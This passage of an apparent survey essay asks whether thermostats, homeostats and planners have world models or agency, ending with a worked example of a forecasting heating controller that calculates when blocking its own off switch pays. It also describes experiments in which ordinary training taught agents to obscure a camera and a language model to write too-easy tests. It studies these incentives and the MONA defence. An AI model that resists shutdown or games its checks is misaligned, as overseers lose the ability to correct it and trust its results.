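In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) treats the regulator and the world as two computer programs. He measures regulation by Δ, the number of bits by which running the regulator reduces the length of the shortest program that could print the world's output. He counts the regulator as containing a model if the two programs share information, meaning that knowing the regulator shortens the description of the world. His theorem sets an upper bound on the probability of any particular pair of regulator and world, given the output. The bound halves for each bit by which their shared information falls short of Δ.

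Unlike Conant and Ashby's result, this one doesn't require fixed probabilities for the system's states. It only describes which pairs of programs are likely, so it can't be used to determine what is inside a given thermostat. The shared information also doesn't necessarily help anyone predict the effects of an action.

### The integrator as a model of a constant

Control engineers have a more rigorous result, the internal model principle, from a 1976 paper by Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham. As Ruffini summarizes it, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must, under suitable conditions, contain a copy of the process that generates them. The classical version applies to linear systems, in which doubling a cause doubles its effect.

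Integral control shows how modest such a copy can be. In steady weather, a room at 20 °C loses heat at a constant rate, and the process that generates a constant has a very short description:

loss at the next step = loss now

The integral controller's running total of the error changes like this:

total at the next step = total now + *k* × error

Here *k* is a fixed number that determines how quickly the total responds. Once the room settles at 20 °C, the error is zero and the second rule becomes "total at the next step = total now", which is the same as the first rule. The total keeps its value, so the heater continues to cancel the heat loss even though the error is zero. In this sense the integrator is a model of a constant. A proportional controller has no part that keeps a value when the error is zero, which is why it left the room slightly too cold.

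A single integrator models only a constant disturbance. Suppose the outside temperature falls by one degree an hour, so that the heat needed to hold the room at 20 °C rises by 200 watts an hour. The integrator's total has to keep rising, and it rises only while there is an error. If the controller adds 1 kW of heat for each degree of error that lasts an hour, the room will settle at 0.2 degrees too cold for as long as the fall continues. To remove that error, the controller needs a second integrator, which models a steady change. To cancel a regular daily rise and fall perfectly, it needs a component that oscillates once every 24 hours.

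These copies do predict something, since they continue the disturbance's pattern when the error has vanished. But an integrator doesn't represent the boiler, the house or the people in it, and it can't compute what would happen if it acted differently.

An ordinary on/off thermostat has no integrator, and the internal model principle doesn't apply to it. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) set out the assumptions behind a general version of the principle. One is that the controller no longer depends on its input once the system is on target. They note that this fails for a controller that corrects errors in the presence of noise and has some margin around its target, because it must keep reacting to stay within the margin. The assumption fails in much the same way for a thermostat with a dead band, even without noise, because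 the strip's reading determines when it switches.

Another assumption is that, once everything has settled, each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues find this hard to motivate. The room in the worked example violates it, because its temperature keeps cycling and its heater keeps switching on and off even when the weather stays the same.

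Thobani objects that even this principle counts too many things as models. He describes a bicycle with a suspension spring. The bumpy ground is the source of disturbances, the frame is the thing to keep level, and the spring is the controller. The spring's length is different for each height of the ground, and with suitable definitions the spring meets the principle's criteria for an internal model. Thobani thinks a real model must also make predictions that represent the system and that an agent can use to guide its behaviour. By that standard, neither the spring nor the thermostat has a model.

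### Beliefs that an observer can assign

Virgo and colleagues accept that many devices regulate well without an obvious model. Their theorem covers these devices too, but it concerns whether an observer can consistently describe a regulator as having beliefs. They build on the regulating set from the previous section, a set of paired device and environment states that the system never leaves and in which the condition always holds.

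The observer chooses a regulating set and assigns a belief to each state of the device. The belief is that the environment is in one of the states that the set pairs with that device state. In symbols, if *R* is the regulating set and *x* is a state of the device, the belief is

ψ(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) is in *R*}

The beliefs also have to change sensibly. Someone who held the device's belief, took its action and saw its next sensor reading could rule out any state of the environment that could not have followed. The belief assigned to the device's next state may omit some of what that person would learn, but it may not rule out a state that is still possible. Virgo and colleagues prove that the beliefs meet this condition exactly when the system never leaves *R*. If a belief is true before a step, the pair of states is in *R*, so the next pair is also in *R* and the next belief is true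 as well.

The observer assigns a goal in a similar way, by listing for each device state the environment states in which the condition holds. The theorem is that a device is a good regulator if and only if the observer can assign it beliefs that change consistently, always imply its goal is met, and are free of contradiction in at least one state. The theorem applies to regulators of any complexity and needs none of the extra assumptions of the internal model principle.

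In the worked room, with steady weather at 0 °C, the regulating set assigns the thermostat two "beliefs": when the heater is on, that the room is at least 19.4 °C but below 20.5 °C, and when it is off, that the room is above 19.5 °C but no warmer than 20.6 °C. Both imply that the temperature is within the permitted range of 19 to 21 °C. The strip's reading is far more precise than either belief, but the rules allow the thermostat to discard it. Over a whole 75-minute cycle, each limit of the believed range shifts by 0.1 °C.

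The beliefs an observer assigns to a system can have even less content. Virgo and colleagues discuss a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore only one belief, that the door and everything around it are in the regulating set. Whatever happens, the observer can say that the doorstop has updated this belief and arrived at the same one. The door may behave in complicated ways, but nothing in the doorstop varies with its behaviour. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and say it isn't necessarily a good idea to take it seriously. Their example at the other extreme is a detective who rules out suspects as the evidence comes in, and whose assigned beliefs would reflect what she really knows. The thermostat is much closer to the doorstop than to the detective.

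The theorem also allows one device to have many models. If a device would regulate successfully in some environment, an observer can interpret it as having a model of that environment, even if the device is somewhere else. A thermostat that could regulate the temperature of either a flat in Oslo or a cottage in Cornwall can therefore be interpreted as having a model of both. Virgo and colleagues accept that whether a device has a model depends on the observer, and they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers must start by building a model.

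The updating rule tests the beliefs only against the action that the device actually takes in its present state, which is the most important detail for the argument about power-seeking. The beliefs could pass this test equally well in two houses that would respond completely differently if the thermostat did something else, and a planner needs to know that difference.

### The dispute over Watt's governor

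Philosophers have similarly argued about whether the parts of a regulator represent anything. Their standard example is the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. The engine turns a spindle that carries two hinged arms with heavy balls on the ends. When the engine speeds up, the arms rise and a linkage closes the steam valve a little. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

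In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), Tim van Gelder contrasted Watt's governor with an imaginary one that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and then adjusts the valve. He argued that Watt's governor, unlike the imaginary one, doesn't manipulate representations. The angle of its arms matches the engine's speed only when the engine is running steadily. The rest of the time, the angle and the speed are continuously changing each other, and he thought that equations for this mutual influence explain the governor better than the idea that the angle represents the speed.

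William Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that the angle of the arms is a representation because of how the governor uses it. The angle carries information about the speed, and the valve responds to the speed only through the angle, which is why Watt needed the arms. An engineer who left out what the arms stand for could write down the equations without explaining why the governor works.

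Bechtel's argument seems stronger. A slow thermometer still indicates the temperature, even though it lags behind changes. On his view, the bend in a thermostat's strip represents the temperature of the room. But his argument concerns the present value of one variable. It does not show that the governor represents what would happen if the valve opened further, so one can agree with Bechtel and still deny that the governor has a world model.

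### When competence does require a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger theorem about agents that can do many different things. The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. After each action, the environment moves to a new state with a fixed probability, called a transition probability. A table of all these probabilities would be a full world model, because one could use it to simulate the result of any course of action.

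The agent receives a goal and chooses actions. A simple goal specifies that some condition must hold now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. A goal may also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is competent, meaning that its chance of achieving any goal up to some depth *n* is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They call δ the failure rate.

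Their first theorem is that one can then recover every transition probability *P* from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method amounts to offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot has to press a worn lift button that works half the time. Its goal is to press the button 100 times and have it work either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. Its actions show which outcome it is aiming for. If *r* is 30, a competent robot aims for "more than 30", and if *r* is 70, it aims for "at most 70". A perfect robot switches when *r* is close to 50, which reveals that the button works about half the time. An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, so its choices give a less precise estimate of the probability.

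For a transition with *P* = 0.5, the formula gives these limits on the error:

| Depth of goals | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.24 |
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

At depth 2 the guarantee is worthless, because anyone could guess 0.5 for every probability and never be wrong by more than 0.5. At depth 101 an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must encode the probability to within about 0.07. An agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible one needs goals of depth 901 for the same guarantee. The theorem is weaker for rare events, because the permitted error can be large compared with their probability.

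Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that break the theorem's assumptions, training them in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging evidence that the result doesn't depend on unrealistic competence, although 20 states is a very small world.

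The second theorem concerns agents whose goals must all come true immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices put no useful limit on any transition probability. Suppose that one button works 90 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent. The agent presses the first, but it would do the same if the figures were 20 and 10 per cent. It needs to know which action is best for each immediate goal, but it doesn't need the probabilities required to simulate what happens later.

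A thermostat falls outside the first theorem because it has essentially one job. The proof requires competence at *n* different goals that test the agent's expectations, though not at every possible goal. Turning the dial gives a thermostat a new target temperature, but not a new kind of task. The theorem's goals also leave out "always", the natural way to express indefinite upkeep. A chain of a hundred "next" sub-goals can describe a hundred steps of upkeep, but a finite chain can't express a condition that must hold forever. Even the maintenance robot that Richens and colleagues use as an example has an achievement goal, which is to repair a machine or alert an engineer.

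A caretaker who could carry out hundreds of different repairs, each with many steps, would come much closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, even if every repair was meant to keep one room warm. The caretaker's world model would come from the variety of the repairs, since a thermostat serves the same purpose without a model. Richens and colleagues say their proof shows only that an agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

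## Whether a thermostat is an agent

Instrumental convergence is a thesis about agents, so it seems to matter whether a thermostat is one. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) quotes a very broad definition from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an agent is anything we can view as sensing its environment and acting on it. A thermostat does both. Russell and Norvig also rank agents in five kinds of increasing sophistication, and *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) gives the thermostat as a standard example of a simple agent. But that paper defends a narrower conception that requires agents to deliberate, which a thermostat doesn't do.

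Choosing a definition of "agent" settles only how we use the word. A definition is useful for the power-seeking argument if we have some reason to expect that a system that meets it will protect itself or gather resources.

### Purpose as negative feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued that some machines have purposes of their own. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces their essay to wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between the present state and an intended one.

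The essay classifies objects by what they do rather than how they work inside. It defines behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, and calls behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a goal. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in this sense, but a clock isn't, because its orderly motion isn't directed towards any particular final condition. Some purposeful behaviour involves continuous feedback from the goal, but a frog's strike at a fly doesn't, because the frog moves too fast to correct its aim on the way.

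Rosenblueth and colleagues then rank feedback behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba follows a source without extrapolating its path. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" never mentions a thermostat, but its classification clearly covers one. A thermostat and its boiler together are active, purposeful, guided by feedback and non-predictive, like the amoeba. A controller with a derivative term would presumably count as a first-order predictor, since it extrapolates the current trend of the error. However, the order of prediction doesn't quite measure lookahead. A cat chasing a mouse is a first-order predictor that has to extrapolate the mouse's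 path, but it need not compare the outcomes of different routes it could take. Second-order prediction, as in throwing a stone at a moving target, comes closer to lookahead because the stone's path depends on the throw.

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the essay's definitions were too loose. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that a perfectly static object would exhibit "behaviour" if the things around it moved. He also noted that the essay defines a goal as a "correlation" with another object or event without defining correlation, which ordinarily means little more than some mutual relationship. If that is enough, almost anything could be a goal.

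Rosenblueth and colleagues already answer the first point in their 1943 essay. They concede that "behaviour" alone is too broad to be useful, and they narrow it with subdivisions. They would class a static object as passive because it supplies no energy. The second point is harder to answer, because they define purpose by what "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and they admit this is vague. They keep the concept because voluntary action seems to require it. When we decide to drink from a glass, we choose the purpose, not the separate muscle movements.

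Even if we accept this definition, it gives no reason to expect a thermostat to protect itself. Negative feedback corrects an error that already exists, and a working power supply gives the thermostat no error to correct.

### Beliefs and goals as useful descriptions

Another approach is to ask whether it helps to describe a machine as having beliefs and goals. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, ascribes three possible beliefs to a simple thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also ascribes one goal to it, that the room should be OK. On this account, the thermostat has no beliefs about the weather, its own beliefs, or even whether the heating is on.

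McCarthy, a computer scientist, admits that people can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, and that he is partly trying to provoke those who consider such talk sloppy. But he thinks the ascription is legitimate because the beliefs are consistent, come from observation, and lead to actions that suit the goal. They also apply to thermostats in general, however they measure temperature. He prefers to ascribe only as many beliefs as he needs to explain what a machine does, so he ascribes none to a stone.

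A fault in McCarthy's own house shows the limits of the beliefs he ascribes to thermostats. It was too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether one of the thermostats had a false belief about the temperature. The cause was a stuck valve, which had kept a controller from shutting off the hot water. The household turned the whole system off until the house had cooled, then let both floors warm up together. The system was physically able to do the same, but McCarthy writes that it lacked "the knowledge or the will". He imagines a more advanced system that would know whether its actions had worked, report failures and adapt to them.

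The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting a system the intentional stance. We treat the system as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. He doesn't count everything we can describe this way as a believer. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but this wouldn't help us predict anything we didn't already know. A thermostat is a borderline case. It has no concept of heat, and the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

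Dennett then imagines a more capable thermostat. It can see people shivering, understand them when they say they are cold, and work out that the weather is probably bad because it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses its own fuel, finds the cheapest reliable supplier and checks the draught-proofing. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do, until it would work only as a heating system for a room. Dennett thinks we can then say that it has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

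Dennett's improved thermostat is much more like a caretaker, and securing fuel is a step that instrumental convergence would lead us to expect. But Dennett simply stipulated that it could do this. Better senses would improve its information about the room without making it plan, whereas choosing a supplier requires it to compare options. He adds both abilities together because his subject is belief, so he doesn't need to separate them.

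Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two ways of describing a system's behaviour. A device description states which output follows each input, and an agent description states a goal that the outputs serve. They start with equal odds and use Bayes' rule to update them on the behaviour. In one version, each extra bit in a description halves its prior probability. If one description of each kind predicts the behaviour perfectly and we ignore all the others, the probability that the system is an agent is

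1 / (1 + 2^(*g* − *d*))

where *g* is the length of the goal description in bits and *d* is the length of the device description. If the goal description is ten bits shorter, the probability is about 99.9 per cent. If the lengths are equal, it is 50 per cent.

Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on a "knife edge" because "if it is colder than the set point, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the set point" are about equally simple descriptions. A difference of one bit would move the probability that it is an agent from a half to two-thirds or one-third, so the classification could depend on the language we used to write the descriptions.

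Their other example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It contains a network that proposes moves directly from the board position and plays well even without the program's search through future moves. A device description of this network would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The network therefore looks strongly like an agent by this measure, although it only reacts to the position. A short goal description can be evidence that a system is good at something, but not that it chooses actions by comparing their consequences.

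### The rewired heater

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two problems with comparing descriptions. If a system has only a few possible behaviours, its device description is so short that stating a goal can't shorten it. The comparison also considers only what the system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to reducing the flow of water, so the comparison may count it as an agent, even though the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

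They propose instead to count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A policy is the rule that determines what a system does in each situation. Their example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If it chooses right, its chance of reaching the cheese is

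0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets so slippery that the mouse moves the way it chooses only a quarter of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that is aware of the change will choose left. Its choice depends on what its actions do, which is why it counts as an agent.

Kenton and colleagues imagine changing a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is too cold, which now makes the room colder. Because the thermostat does not adapt, it is not an agent. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to most systems that learn from rewards. The training process would produce a different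 policy in a different environment, but the finished policy does not adapt.

McCarthy defines deliberate action with a different counterfactual: an output is deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. A thermostat arguably meets this condition, because turning the dial changes both the goal we ascribe to it and when the heating comes on. But it does not respond to a change in what its actions achieve, and only that kind of response would require it to be sensitive to consequences.

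Ashby's homeostat does respond to such a change, because it switches to new settings after someone reverses a connection. Its switches do, crudely, what the designer would do for a thermostat, so the homeostat seems to pass the test that the thermostat fails. This is an inference from Kenton and colleagues' definition, and it is debatable. They describe agents as acting differently if they "knew" that the world worked differently, and the homeostat finds out only by failing. But they also allow the mouse to become aware of a change through repeated trials, so learning from failure seems to be enough.

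A more serious doubt is that the homeostat keeps the first setting that holds its magnets within limits instead of looking for the best policy. It changes that setting only when the magnets go outside those limits, even if its environment has changed. The homeostat therefore passes the test if a machine only has to change its policy when the old one stops working, but fails if the policy has to suit each new environment as well as possible.

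On the looser reading, a system can pass the test without foresight. The homeostat changes its wiring only after a magnet has swung too far. If someone reaches for the mains switch, no magnet moves, so the homeostat does nothing to stop them.

A system can also have foresight and fail the test. For example, a controller might plan the heating a day ahead using a fixed model of the heater. If we replace the heater with a cooler and don't update the model, the controller will keep choosing the wrong action, even though it compares predicted consequences every time. Adapting to new effects and looking ahead are separate abilities, and the power-seeking argument depends on looking ahead.

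### Frames and degrees

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) doubt that there is a single right answer. They start from an earlier account's four conditions for agency: the system has a boundary between itself and its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue it. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on choices we make in advance, which they call a reference frame.

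The thermostat illustrates several of these choices. We can draw its boundary in different places. We can say that it adapts whenever its output changes, as when it switches the heat on, or that it never adapts because it follows one fixed rule. Whether it has a goal also depends on what we count as a meaningful goal, since we could say that a broken thermostat with its output stuck at 20 °C has the goal of setting the temperature to 20 °C.

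Abel and colleagues are probably right that "is it an agent?" has no answer until we make these choices. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames to later work. But once we have chosen a frame, the remaining questions can have definite answers. A thermostat considered without its designer does not adapt to a rewired heater, regardless of who observes it. Moving the boundary to include the designer adds a person who can foresee consequences, but it does not give the metal strip any foresight.

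*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that we can't tell whether a system is an agent from its behaviour alone, because external constraints may keep it from doing what it otherwise could. A person whose body can't carry out an intended action is still an agent. According to the paper, a thermostat falls short because it has no internal process for evaluating alternatives.

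If agency comes in degrees and has several components, we can assess each component separately. Miehling and colleagues list three components of what they call functional agency: generating actions towards an objective, representing how actions relate to outcomes, and adapting when that relationship changes. They score a thermostat as "reactive" on the first and "none" on the other two, and conclude that it lacks functional agency. By contrast, they say an advanced robotic gripper models how its grip moves an object and can adjust its policy after failures.

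The homeostat would have an unusual score on this scale because it changes the connection between its inputs and outputs after a failure, much as the gripper adapts, but has no representation of outcomes. Miehling and colleagues base their definition on Kenton and colleagues' test but add an outcome model as a separate requirement, the one that matters most for power-seeking. The homeostat therefore seems to satisfy the original test but not the new definition.

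Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, use four characteristics that tend to increase agency, especially in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so
- directness of impact, the degree to which it acts without a human in between
- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if built for a measurable objective
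- long-term planning, the degree to which it makes connected decisions or predictions over a long period

By these measures, a thermostat would presumably score high on directness and fairly high on goal-directedness. It would score low on underspecification, because its designer fixed exactly when it switches, and zero on planning. Adding the scores together would hide that nearly all of the total comes from characteristics that don't lead to self-protection. Chan and colleagues similarly describe factory robots as highly autonomous but without agency, because the robots work within strict limits and affect only the product they are making.

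Two papers from 2026 set stricter conditions for agency. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) requires at least some of each of five elements: perception, intent, constraint, feedback, and a way of weighing what matters in the current situation. A thermostat has a sensor and feedback, and perhaps a minimal kind of intent in its set point, but it has no way of weighing whether the temperature matters today. Ferreira notes that feedback explains how a system pursues a target, but not whether that target should be active.

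Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes between executing a policy and generating one. One of his examples is a Kubernetes operator, a program that manages other software. Much like a thermostat, it compares the observed state with the desired state and applies corrections that a developer chose in advance. Foster says it isn't an agent because its policy is fixed. He places systems on a continuum from fixed procedures through adjustable policies and planners to systems that work out new courses of action in open environments. A thermostat belongs at the start of that continuum, and the homeostat a little further along, since its switches choose only among settings that Ashby built in.

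### What the power-seeking argument requires

The table applies the main tests to a thermostat, a homeostat and a planning system, which uses a world model to compare the consequences of different actions. Most of the entries for the homeostat and the planning system are inferences from the definitions.

| Test | Thermostat | Homeostat | Planning system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects errors by negative feedback | yes | yes, once it has a stable setting | yes, if it observes results and replans |
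| Beliefs and a goal help us predict it | slightly | slightly | yes, often a great deal |
| Its goal is shorter to describe than its mechanism | about equal | unclear, because the goal doesn't predict its blind trials | usually |
| Adapts if its actions have new effects | no, unless we include the designer | yes, after a failure | yes, if its model is updated |
| Represents the outcomes of its actions | no | no | yes |
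| Compares alternatives by their predicted outcomes | no | no | yes |

The last two rows list what the power-seeking argument requires. To protect its power supply for the sake of the room's temperature, a system must represent the connection between losing power and a cold room, and that representation must affect which action it chooses. Otherwise, any protection must come from the system's designer or its history.

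None of the tests in the first four rows guarantees either property. The thermostat corrects errors without either property, AlphaGo's move-proposing network has a goal that is easy to describe, and the homeostat recovers even when its actions have the opposite effect. We can reasonably call any of these systems an agent, but the word is then no reason to predict that the system will resist shutdown.

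The two properties may not be enough for power-seeking either, since a chess program that considers only moves on the board has both.

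## What changes when a controller looks ahead

The chess program shows that lookahead can be harmless. To find out when it becomes harmful, we can add prediction to a heating controller and see what the controller does differently.

Suppose it is −10 °C outside overnight, and the room with the 5 kW heater can't be held at 19 °C, the bottom of the permitted range, even at full heat. If the room is at 19.5 °C when the cold arrives, it falls below 19 °C in about 35 minutes. A controller with a weather forecast could heat the room to 21 °C beforehand, and it would then stay above 19 °C for about two hours. The forecast helps the controller keep the room in range slightly better, and nothing about this looks like power-seeking.

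### Acting after a failure or before it

In *On proactivity and maintenance goals*, Duff, Harland and Thangarajah (2006) distinguished between reactive and proactive maintenance goals for software agents. With a reactive goal, the agent acts once the condition has failed, as a thermostat does. With a proactive goal, it acts when it predicts that the condition will fail, as the controller with the forecast does. Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues built the same distinction into a formal account of agents that keep explicit beliefs, goals and plans in *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*.

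*Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) defines a maintenance goal by its name, the condition to maintain, the plans that can restore that condition, and a time after which the agent drops the goal. A programmer could presumably set that time very late.

A reactive agent needs a safety margin because it can't predict problems. The thermostat switches on at 19.5 °C even though the room is allowed to fall to 19 °C. Similarly, a robot might have to turn back at 20 per cent charge, but if it can predict its battery use, it needs only enough charge for the journey home.

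Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of goal on a simulated Mars rover, using a scenario from Duff and colleagues' paper. The rover moves around a 20-by-20 grid and has to visit randomly chosen places. Each move uses one unit of its 40-unit battery, and the only charger is at a depot in the centre. The reactive limit is 20 units, roughly the distance from the depot to the farthest corner. The proactive limit is the number of moves the rover needs to return to the depot from its current cell. A rover three cells from the depot with 20 units left has already broken the reactive condition, but it can keep exploring under the proactive one.

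They tested reactive and proactive goals, each with Duff and colleagues' simpler method and with a planner that simulates many possible sequences of actions before each move. All four versions visited every place, so the test compared battery use, averaged over 100 runs with up to 15 places to visit. The simple reactive version used the most battery, followed by the simple proactive version, the reactive planner and the proactive planner. The planner saved battery partly by combining journeys, which is why even its reactive version beat the simple proactive one.

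A rover that recharges before it needs to is acquiring a resource because it will be useful later, as instrumental convergence predicts. But the rover never takes more than 40 units, and it can get them only from its own depot. Wu and colleagues also specify that the rover does nothing if it has nowhere to go and no condition has failed, because waiting is the best way to maintain the current state. That is true on their grid, where only the rover's own movements drain the battery, but waiting may be a poor policy when something else can break the condition.

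### A switch that someone may press

Suppose a controller looks *H* hours ahead and scores 1 for each hour the room is in range. While it runs, the room stays in range. After each hour, there is a 1 per cent chance that a person will switch the controller off for good, and the room then goes cold. The controller can block the switch. Blocking it takes an hour, during which the room is out of range, but afterwards nobody can switch the controller off.

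If the controller leaves the switch alone, the chance that it is still running in the second hour is 0.99, in the third hour 0.99², and so on. Adding these up gives the expected number of hours in range:

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^(*H* − 1) = (1 − 0.99^*H*) / 0.01

If the controller blocks the switch, it gets *H* − 1 hours for certain, where *H* is its horizon in hours. Leaving the switch alone is better with a horizon of 14 hours, by 13.13 hours to 13, but blocking is better with a horizon of 15, by 14 hours to 13.99.

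Beyond that point the gap grows quickly. Leaving the switch alone never gives more than 100 expected hours, however far ahead the controller looks, because someone presses the switch after 100 hours on average. Blocking the switch gives 8,759 expected hours over a year of 8,760.

Much smaller risks are also enough to make blocking the switch worthwhile if the horizon is long. The earlier the controller is switched off, the more hours it loses. When the risk per hour *p* is small, leaving the switch alone loses about *pH*(*H* − 1)/2 hours in total over a horizon of *H* hours, and blocking is better once this exceeds the one hour that blocking takes.

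| Horizon | Blocking pays if the risk per hour is above about |
|---|---|
| one day | 1 in 270 |
| one week | 1 in 14,000 |
| one year | 1 in 38 million |
| ten years | 1 in 3.8 billion |

With a one-year horizon, the necessary risk is about 2.6 in 100 million per hour, or someone pressing the switch about once in 4,400 years. If the horizon is ten times longer, the necessary risk is about a hundred times smaller.

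Some systems have no fixed horizon but give each hour only a fraction γ (gamma), the discount factor, of the weight of the hour before. Such a system does better by blocking the switch whenever γ is greater than 1/(1 + √*p*). For a risk of 1 per cent the threshold is about 0.91, so a controller that discounts each hour by 5 per cent (γ = 0.95) would block the switch, and one that discounts by 10 per cent (γ = 0.90) would not.

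### Removing one element at a time

The incentive in the switch example depends on several conditions besides an endless job, and it disappears if any one of them is removed. The table gives the predicted score for a year, except in the short-horizon row.

| Version | Leave the switch alone | Block it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 8,759 |
| Horizon of 14 hours | 13.13 | 13 |
| Switch missing from the model | 8,760 | 8,759 |
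| No action that blocks the switch | 100 | not available |
| Hours switched off count as success | 8,760 | 8,759 |

A controller with a short horizon can keep the room warm for decades by recalculating every hour, always looking 14 hours ahead. Each time, it calculates again that blocking isn't worth an hour. The people who installed it may want the room kept warm indefinitely, but each decision depends only on the next 14 hours.

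Whether a 14-hour horizon is short enough depends on the risk of shutdown. If the chance of being switched off is 10 per cent an hour, blocking the switch gives more hours in range, on average, once the horizon reaches six hours. If someone is already walking towards the switch and will certainly press it at the end of the hour, a three-hour horizon is enough, because blocking gives two hours in range and doing nothing gives one. A controller that does nothing about a small chance of shutdown may therefore still resist when shutdown is imminent. A very short horizon avoids this but also rules out useful preparation, such as ordering a boiler part that takes two weeks to arrive.

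When the switch is missing from its model, the controller predicts 8,760 hours in range but gets 100 on average, and this error makes it harmless. The controller's own experience is unlikely to correct the error, because a permanent shutdown ends that experience, but training on records from other controllers could.

A controller with no action for blocking its off switch cannot prevent shutdown, even if it predicts the shutdown perfectly. This holds however far ahead the controller looks and whatever the level of risk, but only if no other available action has the same effect. An action called "lock the cupboard", for example, might also block the switch.

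If hours switched off count fully as success, the controller gains nothing by blocking the switch and loses the hour it spends doing so. This works only if those hours count almost as much as warm ones. With a 1 per cent chance of being switched off each hour, a controller that leaves the switch alone will be off for an average of about 8,660 hours in a year. If each of those hours counts for less than about 0.9999 of a warm hour, the controller still scores higher by blocking the switch.

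If hours switched off count in full, a controller that keeps the room in range only 95 per cent of the time while running would score more by being switched off, so it would have a reason to get someone to press the switch. To remove both this incentive and the incentive to avoid being switched off, an hour switched off should count for exactly what the controller would have expected to score by running. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite early studies of goals that avoid such incentives, by Armstrong and by Soares and colleagues, but write that reliable methods are not yet clear.

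### Training a system to be short-sighted

A programmer can write a 14-hour horizon into a heating controller, but a system that learns from rewards acquires its horizon in training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive later. If a system practised the switch example over 15 hours, blocking would get credit for the 14 warm hours that followed, and the system would learn to block.

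In *MONA* (2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", Farquhar and colleagues proposed giving each action credit only for what it earns immediately. To keep the system useful, an overseer looks at each action and adds a reward according to how good its later effects seem likely to be. The two methods score an action like this:

ordinary training: reward now + discounted later rewards

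MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval now

The overseer looks ahead, and the system learns to do what the overseer approves of. In the switch example, blocking the switch would earn nothing in the hour it takes, while leaving it alone would earn 1. The system would learn to block the switch only if the overseer's approval for blocking it exceeded the approval for leaving it alone by more than 1.

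One of their tests closely resembles the switch example. In a small grid world, an agent pushes boxes into a hole while a camera watches, and the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent gets a reward for each box. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera's view and then push in more boxes. Training with MONA did not, because blocking the camera earned no immediate reward. They found the same contrast with language models in two-step tasks. In one, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and ordinary training rewarded it for making the tests too easy.

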